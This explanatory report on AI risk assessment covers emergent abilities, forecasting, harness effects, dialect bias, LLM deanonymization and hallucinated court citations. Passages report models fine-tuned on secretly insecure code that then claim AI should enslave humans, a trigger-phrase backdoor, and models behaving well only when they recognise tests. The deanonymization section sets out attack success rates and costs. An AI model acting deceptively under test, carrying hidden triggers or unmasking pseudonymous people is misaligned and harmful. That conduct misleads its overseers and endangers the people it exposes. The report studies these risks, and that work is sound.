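Later researchers found sudden improvements that the choice of metric does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, at different points in their training. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and a measure of squared error all began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level. This suggests that loss helps predict when an ability will appear, but a developer learns that level only after some model has passed it.

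*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a more theoretical counterexample. It describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, so some abilities do require a certain size. Researchers can work out this minimum because the task is artificial, but nobody can do the same for "help with designing a pathogen".

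Chance also affects what a model can do. A model starts training with random numbers, and a different starting point, or "seed", can lead to a different result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the models formed two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when the researchers replaced strict scoring with a continuous measure of error.

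A sudden jump in ability can come from a gradual change in the odds that a training run produces it. Suppose that 20% of runs produce the ability at one model size, 50% at the next and 80% at a third. A developer that trains only one model at each size could easily see a failure followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the middle size. With different luck, it could have placed that point one size earlier or later.

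Zhao and colleagues also tried a more realistic version. They took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset part of each to random values and trained it further, 80 times with different seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one of which could not even answer in the required format. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around or above the level of random guessing. Nobody has repeated the experiment with frontier models, for which a single training run can be very expensive, so the role of chance at that scale is unknown.

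In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They studied the Pythia family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. On simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose abruptly during training. This conflicts with the smooth curve that Schaeffer and colleagues assumed for each token. On the repetition task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

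The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens it uses. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that attention had been the limiting factor, though only for small models and simple tasks.

These findings can be reconciled with smooth scaling laws. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, its average performance can still improve smoothly. Performance on a broad benchmark could then be predictable even when a particular skill is not. But a specific dangerous ability may depend on just a few skills, which would make it harder to predict.

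### How well forecasts have worked

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) provides the most pessimistic recent evidence. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as models got larger on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance either got worse, improved and then declined, showed no clear trend, varied erratically or improved suddenly.

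Small differences in study design also changed the results. Two earlier studies shared ten tasks, and three of those tasks scaled differently in each study. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one study found a clean trend while the other found rises and falls, partly because the studies offered different numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues relied on existing data and say that better methods might overcome these problems, so 39% may not be a permanent limit.

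Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. In 130 experiments at Apple, they trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the formula −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy (adjusted for guessing), C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For example, if a model scores 40% and α is 0.2, ten times the compute would raise the score to about 56%.

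The formula predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with an average error of about two percentage points, though the error for school maths problems was 5.6 points. The researchers fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance. This was reasonable because lower scores are noisy, but it means the method can't predict when an ability will first appear. A developer worried about a new danger may have only scores near chance to work with.

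Averages across many tasks can be more predictable still. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecast that a larger model, excluded from the calculation, would score 0.3837 on CORE, a collection of 22 tasks. The model scored 0.3865. The forecast could be this close even if the model did better than expected on some tasks and worse on others, so it is little help in predicting any one ability.

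In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) address the problem of scores near chance by measuring how well a model predicts each step of an expert's written solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise a crucial step in its solution. Using these measurements from early in a training run, they predicted accuracy after up to 18 times as much compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

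This method could give developers earlier warning, but only of abilities they think to test. They also need an expert solution, which for a dangerous ability could mean writing out a working attack.

Better forecasts of loss do not solve the problem either. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that loss follows a scaling law even in models with only four million parameters, provided researchers tune the training settings carefully. They saw no law when they tried four combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also rely on earlier evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities. That lets a developer predict a new model's abilities from an existing model with the same loss, but a frontier model may reach a lower loss than any existing model, which leaves the developer with nothing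 to compare it to.

Most of this research concerns pre-training. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements increasingly come from post-training and inference compute, which a forecast based on pre-training compute alone will miss.

Outsiders also lack the data to check forecasts for the most capable models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found only seven systems with both a public estimate of training compute and a measured "time horizon", a common summary of what AI agents can do. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems examined, including every one released in 2026.

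### When training changes a model's conduct

These forecasts all concern ability, but developers can also be wrong about how a model will tend to behave. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

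"Emergent" has a different meaning here. It refers to the surprise that training the model in one narrow type of misconduct affected its behaviour so broadly. The model did not get larger, and it could presumably have written those sentences before the fine-tuning.

As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. This copy did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not enough to cause the effect. They also trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a certain trigger phrase. This model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present but almost never without it, so ordinary testing could easily have missed them.

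The team's extended version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases. Turner, Soligo and colleagues also produced the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. They found it even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and in some models up to 40% of answers were misaligned.

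The effect varies greatly between models, and even an affected model may answer most questions normally. The training data were also consistently bad, while a company's real data may contain only a few bad examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the effect, which is encouraging for a developer that notices the problem.

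Deployers should still take the result seriously, because many of them fine-tune models. Training on 6,000 short examples uses far too little compute to make a company a model provider under the EU guidelines. (Goal drift is a separate problem, since it can occur during a task without any further training.)

### One model with two harnesses

An ability can also go unnoticed because the software around the model, called a harness, does not let the model use it. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that the foundation uses for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps during a task.

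The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models, since every model gets the same harness. For risk assessment, 99.9% may be more relevant, because customers and attackers will choose whatever software works best. The 37-point gap shows how much a harness can matter. But a harness that suits these puzzles will not necessarily help as much with other tasks, such as a cyberattack, so it would be wrong to add 37 points to every other test result.

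Both results were available on the day OpenAI began releasing the model, but the better method often comes later. Chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, lets people get better answers from a sufficiently large model by asking it to write out its steps. A developer that tested such a model before anyone knew the technique would have underestimated what it could do. Deployers can now also add tools, memory and repeated attempts, and the developer may not hear about the results.

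### How far to trust the tests

The length of task an agent can complete is another common measure of ability. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR gave three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and said its figures were not robust. It had warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If a company required extra safeguards above a fixed time horizon, whether a model needed them could depend on which value the company used.

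Changes to a test can also affect the apparent rate of progress. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both an old and a new version of its tasks. He estimated that when the time horizon doubles on the old version, it grows by a factor of about 2.3 (2^1.206) on the new one. The estimate is uncertain with so few systems, but it is a good reason not to combine scores from different versions into a single trend.

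In tests of propensity, a model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluation awareness and the exploitation of loopholes in tests have become more common, and they warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in 60% of tests and always behaves well in those. In the other 40%, and in ordinary use, it breaks a rule 5% of the time. The developer will measure a rate of 2% (0.4 × 5%), less than half the true rate in ordinary use. If the model recognises every test, the developer will measure a rate of zero, and running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that incorrect result.

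### How each surprise changes a ranking

The three kinds of surprise affect a ranking differently. In the invented example below, a developer ranks four risks of a coding agent before release by multiplying severity by likelihood, each scored from 1 to 5. Each of the last three columns shows the scores after a single surprise.

| Risk | Before release | New ability | New propensity | New harness |
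|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes insecure code | 3 × 4 = 12 | 12 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 12 |
| It leaks a customer's data | 4 × 2 = 8 | 8 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| It breaks into another company's computers | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| It gives a user dangerous advice | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 |

A new ability, such as finding unknown security flaws, moves one risk from third place to first. The developer had given that risk a likelihood score of 1 because earlier models lacked the ability, so the old score is no longer valid. A new ability may also create a risk that was never on the list.

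A new propensity raises all four scores but hardly changes the order at the top. The risk of a break-in drops from third to last even though its score has doubled. A developer that watched only the ranking could think this risk had become less important. The ranking also lists the four risks separately, although a single fault in training has made all of them worse.

With a new harness, the ranking of risks depends on the customer. If one customer connects the agent to its email and customer database, data leaks become its largest risk, while the original ranking is still correct for a customer with the old harness. The developer can't give both customers one accurate list, even though they use the same model.

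Each kind of surprise calls for a different check. To catch a new ability, the developer can test the model repeatedly during training and leave a margin below any capability threshold. To catch a change in propensity, the developer must test again after each round of fine-tuning, including on subjects unrelated to the new data. The developer should also test the model with the best harness available and record which one it used. The deployer should test again whenever it adds a tool.

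*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes emergent behaviours and jumps in capability as "known unknowns". Assessors know that these happen but have no comparable history from which to calculate their probability. The paper recommends estimating likelihood in broad bands, such as factors of ten, and recording the assumptions behind each estimate. In the example, the developer would write "earlier models could not do this" beside the likelihood of a break-in, so that anyone who later found the new ability would know which score to change.

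## Bias and privacy as models improve

Bias and privacy loss are two of the best-known AI risks. Each has a subdomain in the MIT repository, and developers have spent years testing models for both. When test results improve, a risk committee has good reason to lower the risk's likelihood score, but a harm can change form while keeping the same name in the register, and the existing test may miss the new form. This has happened with bias tests that rely on names or openly stated race, and with privacy tests that look for leaked training data.

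### Matched texts in two dialects

Researchers used to test language models for racial bias mainly by mentioning race, such as by asking a model to describe a Black person. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested how models respond when only a person's dialect hints at their race. It compared Standard American English with African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak.

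Their main dataset contained 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the translation, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69. The average of these logarithms over all pairs shows how strongly the model associates the word with the dialect.

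Hofmann and colleagues also used unpaired tweets, because people who write in different dialects often write about different topics. The results were similar, and the figures below combine results from both kinds of text.

Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect least with jobs such as professor, psychologist and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard.

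In invented criminal trials, the models judged each defendant only on a text the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English users and 22.8% of Standard American English users. No court would try someone on such a text, so the rates are a poor guide to real trials. The gap between the two groups is the important result, because the texts contained no evidence about the crime.

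The results were not adequately explained by the models marking down any unusual English. The researchers tested this with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with texts containing random errors.

### The effect of size and human feedback

Hofmann and colleagues distinguished overt prejudice, which appears when a prompt names African Americans, from covert prejudice, which appears when a prompt uses African American English without naming them. Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice than smaller ones, but more covert prejudice.

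They also examined human-feedback training, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. They compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without this method, with GPT-3.5. The table shows ratings, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), of the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans or the dialect.

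| Prompt | GPT-3 (no human feedback) | GPT-3.5 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row is large, but the small change in the second is not statistically significant. A company that tested only for overt prejudice would have concluded that its model had improved greatly. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, one of the researchers, described this in Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* as "playing whack-a-mole", because companies had improved at the things people criticised them for.

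OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback between the two models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B with three feedback methods and tested the model before and after. Its covert associations hardly changed with any of the methods.

One explanation is that the feedback data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. The scoring may also be biased. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores to train the main model. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often gave lower scores to texts in African American English and were, on average, four percentage points less accurate at predicting human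 preferences for those texts. Feedback from such a model could reinforce the prejudice.

### What newer models do

The newest model that Hofmann and colleagues tested was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their figures are out of date, but the penalty for dialect has persisted in later models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He asked them yes-or-no questions about short texts, including whether the person was hireable. In one experiment he changed only the person's name, and in the other only the dialect.

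| Change to the text | Average change in "hireable" answers | Models that showed this direction |
|---|---|---|
| A Black name instead of a White one | +3.1 percentage points | 19 of 19 |
| An Arab name instead of a White one | +7.6 percentage points | 19 of 19 |
| African American English instead of Standard American English | −30.5 percentage points | 19 of 19 |

An auditor who swapped names would conclude that these models slightly favour minority applicants, while one who changed the dialect would find a large penalty. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that was easy to check and left the less visible one alone. This explanation fits the pattern, but he could not test it because he did not have access to the companies' training methods.

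The 30-point gap probably overstates what a real applicant would lose. The experiment used only 15 pairs of introductions, into which Törnberg systematically inserted features of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more of these features evoke stronger stereotypes. Many people also switch to standard English when they apply for a job. The penalty is more likely to matter when an employer uses a model to assess interview transcripts or social media posts.

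Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested whether models react to racial identity or to the low status of a dialect. They asked ten models to judge prospective tenants, neighbours and roommates, and included Nigerian Pidgin, which has low status, and Nigerian Standard English, the language of schools and offices. All ten models penalised both Pidgin and African American English. They favoured Nigerian Standard English over the American standard when screening tenants, but penalised it as the relationship became more personal.

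Both status and identity seem to matter, and test results from one setting may not apply to another. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them. The researchers measured the probabilities of adjectives, not decisions about real tenants.

### Which findings did not replicate

The contrast between favourable overt and unfavourable covert associations has held up less well than the dialect penalty. Barnhart and colleagues found unfavourable overt associations with African Americans in every model they tested, though they caution that this measurement is noisy because there are few words for naming a racial group. Llama 3's covert associations also differed from the earlier pattern. The model associated African American English with both very negative and very positive traits, and the standard dialect with neutral ones.

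*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that, in models including GPT-5 Mini, naming a dialect and writing in it produced significantly different amounts of bias in 44 of 60 comparisons. Naming the dialect produced more bias in 70% of cases.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three newer models to rate matched tweets for 12 traits. They concluded that naming the dialect often increases the bias, contrary to Hofmann and colleagues. The increase was clearest when a model saw both tweets together. But when it rated each tweet separately, which is closer to the original method, naming the dialect reduced the bias in two of the three models. Both they and the German researchers named a dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues named a racial group. These results therefore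 limit the original claim about overt prejudice more than they refute it.

Comparing tweets side by side also increased covert bias. For DeepSeek-V3, the average size of the effect grew by 52%. This is a serious problem for employers, who usually want to rank applicants against each other. A developer could test its tool on one application at a time, find it fair, and still sell a tool that discriminates when it draws up a shortlist.

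The researchers tried to correct the bias by training a Llama model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap for half of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets separately, but widened it for eight when the model rated them side by side. The training used scores from separate ratings, so the correction may have been too specific to that setting.

### How hiring tests can hide a difference

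*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) repeated a well-known type of experiment in which researchers send out identical CVs under different names. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, was the only model in the study to favour applicants with typically White names, by 2.12 percentage points. It also favoured men, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gender gap.

Not every model shows the reversal. In *FAIRE* (2025), another set of CV tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B showed bias against Asian and Black applicants. So an employer can't assume that a newer model is fair even by the old test.

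An average can also hide discrimination. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit of more than 360,000 CVs in which leading models gave Black men lower scores and Black women higher ones. Suppose a tool takes three points from Black men and adds three for Black women, and equal numbers of each apply. The average racial gap is zero, but a Black man can still miss an interview because of his lower score.

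Bias can also move from one decision to another. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but recommended lower pay for her. A company that measured only hiring rates would have missed the pay gap.

Health care has similar problems. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) cites evidence that typing errors, colourful language and hints about a patient's gender change models' advice on how urgently the patient needs care. A hospital that tests its software only with tidy, professionally written cases would not find out how the software responds to patients who write in their own words.

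### Memorised data and inferred facts

Privacy tests have traditionally looked for memorisation, where a model reproduces a passage from its training data word for word, including any phone number or diagnosis in it. A developer can test for this by giving the model the beginning of a training document and checking whether it supplies the private details that follow. The developer can reduce the risk by removing personal data and repeated documents before training, or by blocking outputs that copy training data.

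A model can also work out facts about someone from text that seems harmless. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) was the first large demonstration that language models could accurately infer people's location, occupation and income from what they wrote.

Suppose a nurse in a country of 60 million people posts on a forum under a false name. Her posts contain three clues, which fit one person in 100, one in 200 and one in 500. If the clues are independent, only about six people fit all three (60 million ÷ 100 ÷ 200 ÷ 500). Real clues usually overlap, so more people would fit, but a few ordinary details can still rule out almost everyone. An older study found that postcode, date of birth and gender alone could identify 87% of Americans.

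Removing the nurse's personal data from the training set would not prevent this. The model could expose her without leaking any training data, because the clues are in the prompt and the model interprets them with general knowledge, such as which towns have trams or how nurses describe their shifts. A developer would have to remove that general knowledge as well, which would make the model much less useful.

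### Identifying people behind pseudonyms

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, moved from inferring facts about people to identifying them. To avoid exposing anyone, they mostly used people who had already made their identity public, or split one person's posts into two profiles. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then tested whether AI could link the posts to the person's identity or the two profiles to each other.

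In one test, an AI agent with web access tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. It named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and mostly made no guess about the rest. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90% (226 ÷ 251). Its recall, the share of all users it identified, was 67% (226 ÷ 338).

| Test | People to identify | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
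| Find Hacker News users' real identities on the web | 338 | 67% | 90% |
| Match LinkedIn profiles to accounts among 89,000 Hacker News users | 987 | 45% | 99% |
| Match Reddit users' earlier and later comments among 10,000 profiles | 5,000 | About 33% | 99% |
| Match Reddit users' posts in different film communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 99% |

In the LinkedIn test, the best older method, which did not use language models, had a recall of only 0.1%. The film test was harder because the researchers used only people's opinions of films, but people who shared more were still easier to find. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

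Lermen and colleagues accept that these tests may overestimate how often an attacker would succeed, since people who link their accounts to their real names probably care less about anonymity. The models may also have memorised some of the forums during training. More reasoning improved the results, which suggests that memorisation does not fully explain them, but the researchers could not completely separate its effect from that of reasoning.

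Another test used interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had described past research, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly, though the researchers had to check these matches by hand and could not be certain of them. This suggests that organisations cannot rely on removing names to protect people in the interviews or case notes they publish. But other kinds of text may be safer. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which even the best models had difficulty identifying people in anonymised court decisions.

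Precision also depends on how many of the people can be found. Suppose an attacker examines 10,000 accounts with a method that correctly identifies 50% of the people who can be found and names the wrong person for 5% of them. It also produces a false match for 1% of the people who cannot be found. If all 10,000 can be found, the attacker gets 5,000 right and 500 wrong, a precision of 91%. If only 100 can be found, the attacker gets 50 right and 104 wrong, so precision falls to 32%. An attacker can raise precision by making fewer, more confident guesses. Lermen and colleagues estimate that 90% precision would still be possible with a recall of about 9%, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. But a less careful attacker would accuse many innocent people, a separate harm that recall does not measure.

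### How a cheap attack becomes more likely

Each attempt on the web cost between $1 and $4. With 226 successes in 338 attempts, each correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. A skilled investigator would also have recognised the clues, but might have needed hours to find each person.

Suppose an investigator charges $200 per person. A fraudster who expects to gain $20 from each victim would lose money by hiring one, but would make a profit if a model did the same work for $6. The harm to each victim would be the same, but far more people would be worth attacking. A capability threshold based on whether a model can do something no human expert can do would miss this change, because human investigators could already do the work.

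Preventing such attacks is difficult. Websites can limit bulk downloads of their users' posts, and AI companies can look for suspicious requests. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting attacks this way because individual requests resemble ordinary work. A hospital has more control over its own documents. It can treat interviews and case notes as personal data even after removing names, and publish fewer of them.

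### Keeping the register up to date

In the invented example below, a hospital uses AI to screen job applicants and also publishes staff interviews without names. It scores its risks with the usual matrix. The middle column shows the scores after the screening tool passes a bias test that varies applicants' names and the developer finds no memorised personal data in the model. The last column also accounts for dialect bias and how easily the unnamed staff could be identified.

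| Risk | Original score | After the old tests improve | After considering the newer forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Hallucination | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Privacy loss | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 |

The hospital would move money from bias and privacy to hallucination if it relied on the old tests, but would do the opposite if it relied on the newer evidence. The old tests can't justify a low score for the whole entry, but they are still worth running because a new model or update could bring back the original problem.

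The hospital should therefore record which form of harm each test covers. For bias, it could list names, dialect, side-by-side ranking and pay separately, and mark those it has not tested. For privacy, it could separate leaking training data from identifying people from published text. It should still rank bias and privacy as one entry each, because splitting a risk can lower its rank.

It should also review the likelihood of an attack when the price falls, even if no model has gained a new ability and nobody has reported an incident.

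## False citations in court filings

Many false citations in court filings combine hallucination and overreliance, because a chatbot invents a decision and nobody looks it up. Courts in dozens of countries have received such filings. The same combination occurs when a nurse gives a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice.

### From a prompt to a fine

The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas described one such case in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026). Lexos, which owns patents on changing the image of a cursor on a website, had sued the retailer Overstock. In June 2025, Overstock asked the judge to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image".

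1. On 28 June, a patent lawyer with over 30 years' experience drafted Lexos's response and asked ChatGPT for decisions that supported it.
2. For a second draft, he told ChatGPT to take the role of a judge and write an order rejecting Overstock's request, with case law to back it up.
3. A junior lawyer from another firm added exhibit numbers and corrected typing errors. Nobody had asked him to check the law.
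4. On 7 July, the day of the deadline, a local lawyer read the brief before filing it. No citation looked suspicious to him, so he checked none. Two senior lawyers let their names appear on it without reading it.
5. Overstock's lawyers looked up the citations and gave the court a table of the false ones. Eight days later, Lexos asked to correct its brief.
6. The judge discovered the problem only months later, when she reviewed the motions. She imposed sanctions on 2 February 2026.

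The judge listed 11 defects. One cited decision, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and its case number belonged to a Social Security appeal she had heard herself. The brief also attributed invented quotations to real decisions. According to one attributed to *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, courts should not exclude an expert simply for using an incorrect definition. In the real decision, the appeals court had upheld the exclusion of expert testimony that relied on an incorrect definition.

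The judge publicly admonished all five lawyers and set the other penalties according to their role.

| Lawyer | Role | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting lawyer | Used ChatGPT twice, checked nothing and told no one | $5,000 fine; loses permission to appear in this court; must report himself to disciplinary authorities and file a checking procedure |
| Lead lawyer | Did not read the brief | $3,000 fine; must file a checking procedure for his firm |
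| Senior lawyer at the same firm | Did not read the brief | $3,000 fine |
| Local lawyer | Read the brief but checked no citations | $1,000 fine |
| Junior lawyer | Made minor edits | None |

"Overreliance on AI" describes only the first of these lawyers well. The other four relied too much on him, not knowing that he had used ChatGPT. He said that he had never used it before, so long experience with the tool had not made him careless. He also said that he was caring for two dying relatives and had meant to check the citations. A rule that someone looks up every citation would have helped, but training the other four to be sceptical of chatbots might not have.

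A false citation can reach someone who never used a chatbot. Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) describes a lawyer who denied using AI and later said two non-existent cases came from another brief.

### Why a model invents a case

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented facts to both main stages of training. Most of the researchers work at OpenAI.

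In pre-training, a model learns what text is likely. It can learn spelling from patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern, so the model has to have seen it. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the share of such facts a pre-trained model gets wrong will be at least about the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays, even if the data contain no errors.

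The page number of a court decision is arbitrary, but citations follow a very regular format. A model can therefore learn to write citations that look correct without learning which cases exist.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but common tests discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine of them give credit only for correct answers, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. On these tests, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore reward guessing.

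The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper gives 2 for this threshold, which does not match its own formula.)

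| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 | Say "I don't know" |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | Say "I don't know" |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | Answer |

How sure an AI tool should be before it answers depends on its use. If a false citation does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, a legal tool should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Someone looking for ideas for a novel would find such a tool useless.

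The arithmetic shows that the tests create a bad incentive, but not how much changing the tests would reduce hallucination. The remedy also requires models to judge accurately how likely they are to be right. GPT-4 did this well on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but post-training can make a model's confidence less accurate.

### Definitions and search

Measured rates of hallucination depend on what researchers count. Kalai and colleagues count plausible falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) uses an earlier framework that counts any statement absent from the source documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it states a fact that isn't in Wikipedia, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's errors.

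Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are false, and 30 of those repeat errors in its sources. Another 40 answers are true but appear in no source. The first definition counts the 50 false answers as hallucinations, and the second counts the 60 answers that appear in no source (20 false and 40 true). Only 20 answers count under both, even though the rates are similar, at 5% and 6%. A developer that reduced one rate might therefore leave the other almost unchanged.

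Lawyers also disagree about what "hallucination" means. The Sixth Circuit, in *United States v. Farris* (2026), used "hallucinations" for fictitious cases and distinguished them from false quotations. By that definition, the briefs in *Farris* contained three invented quotations but no hallucinations. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Counting only invented cases would leave out almost half of these errors.

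Access to search also changes the results. Without it, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a wrong title for Kalai's dissertation, which a search might well have found. Many legal tools retrieve documents and pass them to the model before it answers. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Those rates are too old to describe the tools lawyers use in late 2026.

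*Farris* shows how search can change the type of error. The lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. The briefs attributed three false quotations to real authorities and misrepresented two of the decisions. Checking only whether those authorities existed would have missed these errors.

### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains the best-known list of these cases, a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He says it covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The hallucinated material includes false quotations and arguments as well as invented cases.

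The reported total rose from 129 cases around the end of May 2025 (The Decoder, *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, 2025) to 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). But the number of new cases per quarter has fallen during 2026.

| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
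| Fourth quarter, to late November | 117 |

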